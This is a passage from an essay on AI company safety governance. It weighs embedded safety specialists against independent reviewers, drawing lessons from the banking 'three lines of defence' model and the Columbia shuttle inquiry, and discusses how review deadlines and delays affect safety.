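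The lines-of-defence model allows considerable autonomy. A team of ten could belong to the first line and choose its own topic and methods, while a central safety team served as the second. Embedded specialists who report to the team's leader would be part of the first line, so a company that replaced its central team with them would remove its second line of defence. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to classify because its safety teams are separate from the teams that build models but ultimately report to the head of research.

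Banks have used the "three lines of defence" model for years, with mixed results. After a series of banking scandals, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk and compliance officers had lacked the status to challenge staff who brought in revenue. A safety reviewer at an AI company could easily have the same problem when challenging a famous researcher who earns many times more.

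### What outside reviewers don't know

Defenders of autonomous teams reply that independent reviewers know less about a model and slow everyone down. They are often right that reviewers know less. A team that has trained a model for months may know that the model behaves oddly only after it has worked with tools for several hours, which a reviewer's standard set of short tests would miss. Shorter schedules make the problem worse, because a reviewer who needs a week to understand a model can contribute little to a test that lasts three days. Obsolete cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.

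But a company can inform an independent reviewer much more easily than it can free a dependent one from pressure to approve a launch. It can let the reviewer follow the training from the start, or have central safety staff spend six months at a time working with a team. The Columbia board wanted a technical authority made up of engineers who understood the shuttle. If a specialist's pay depends on a launch, more information about the model won't remove the pressure to approve it. That is a good reason to have embedded staff do most of the daily safety work and leave the final assessment to someone outside the team.

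Review also causes delays, which can themselves reduce safety. If every change has to go through the same review, a team that discovers a dangerous flaw may have to leave the faulty model in use while the fix waits for approval. A company can avoid this by letting any team restrict or withdraw its own model immediately and requiring approval only to relax a safeguard. It can also set reviewers a deadline, after which the case should go to a senior executive for a decision. If a missed deadline counted as approval, overloaded reviewers would end up approving models that nobody had examined.
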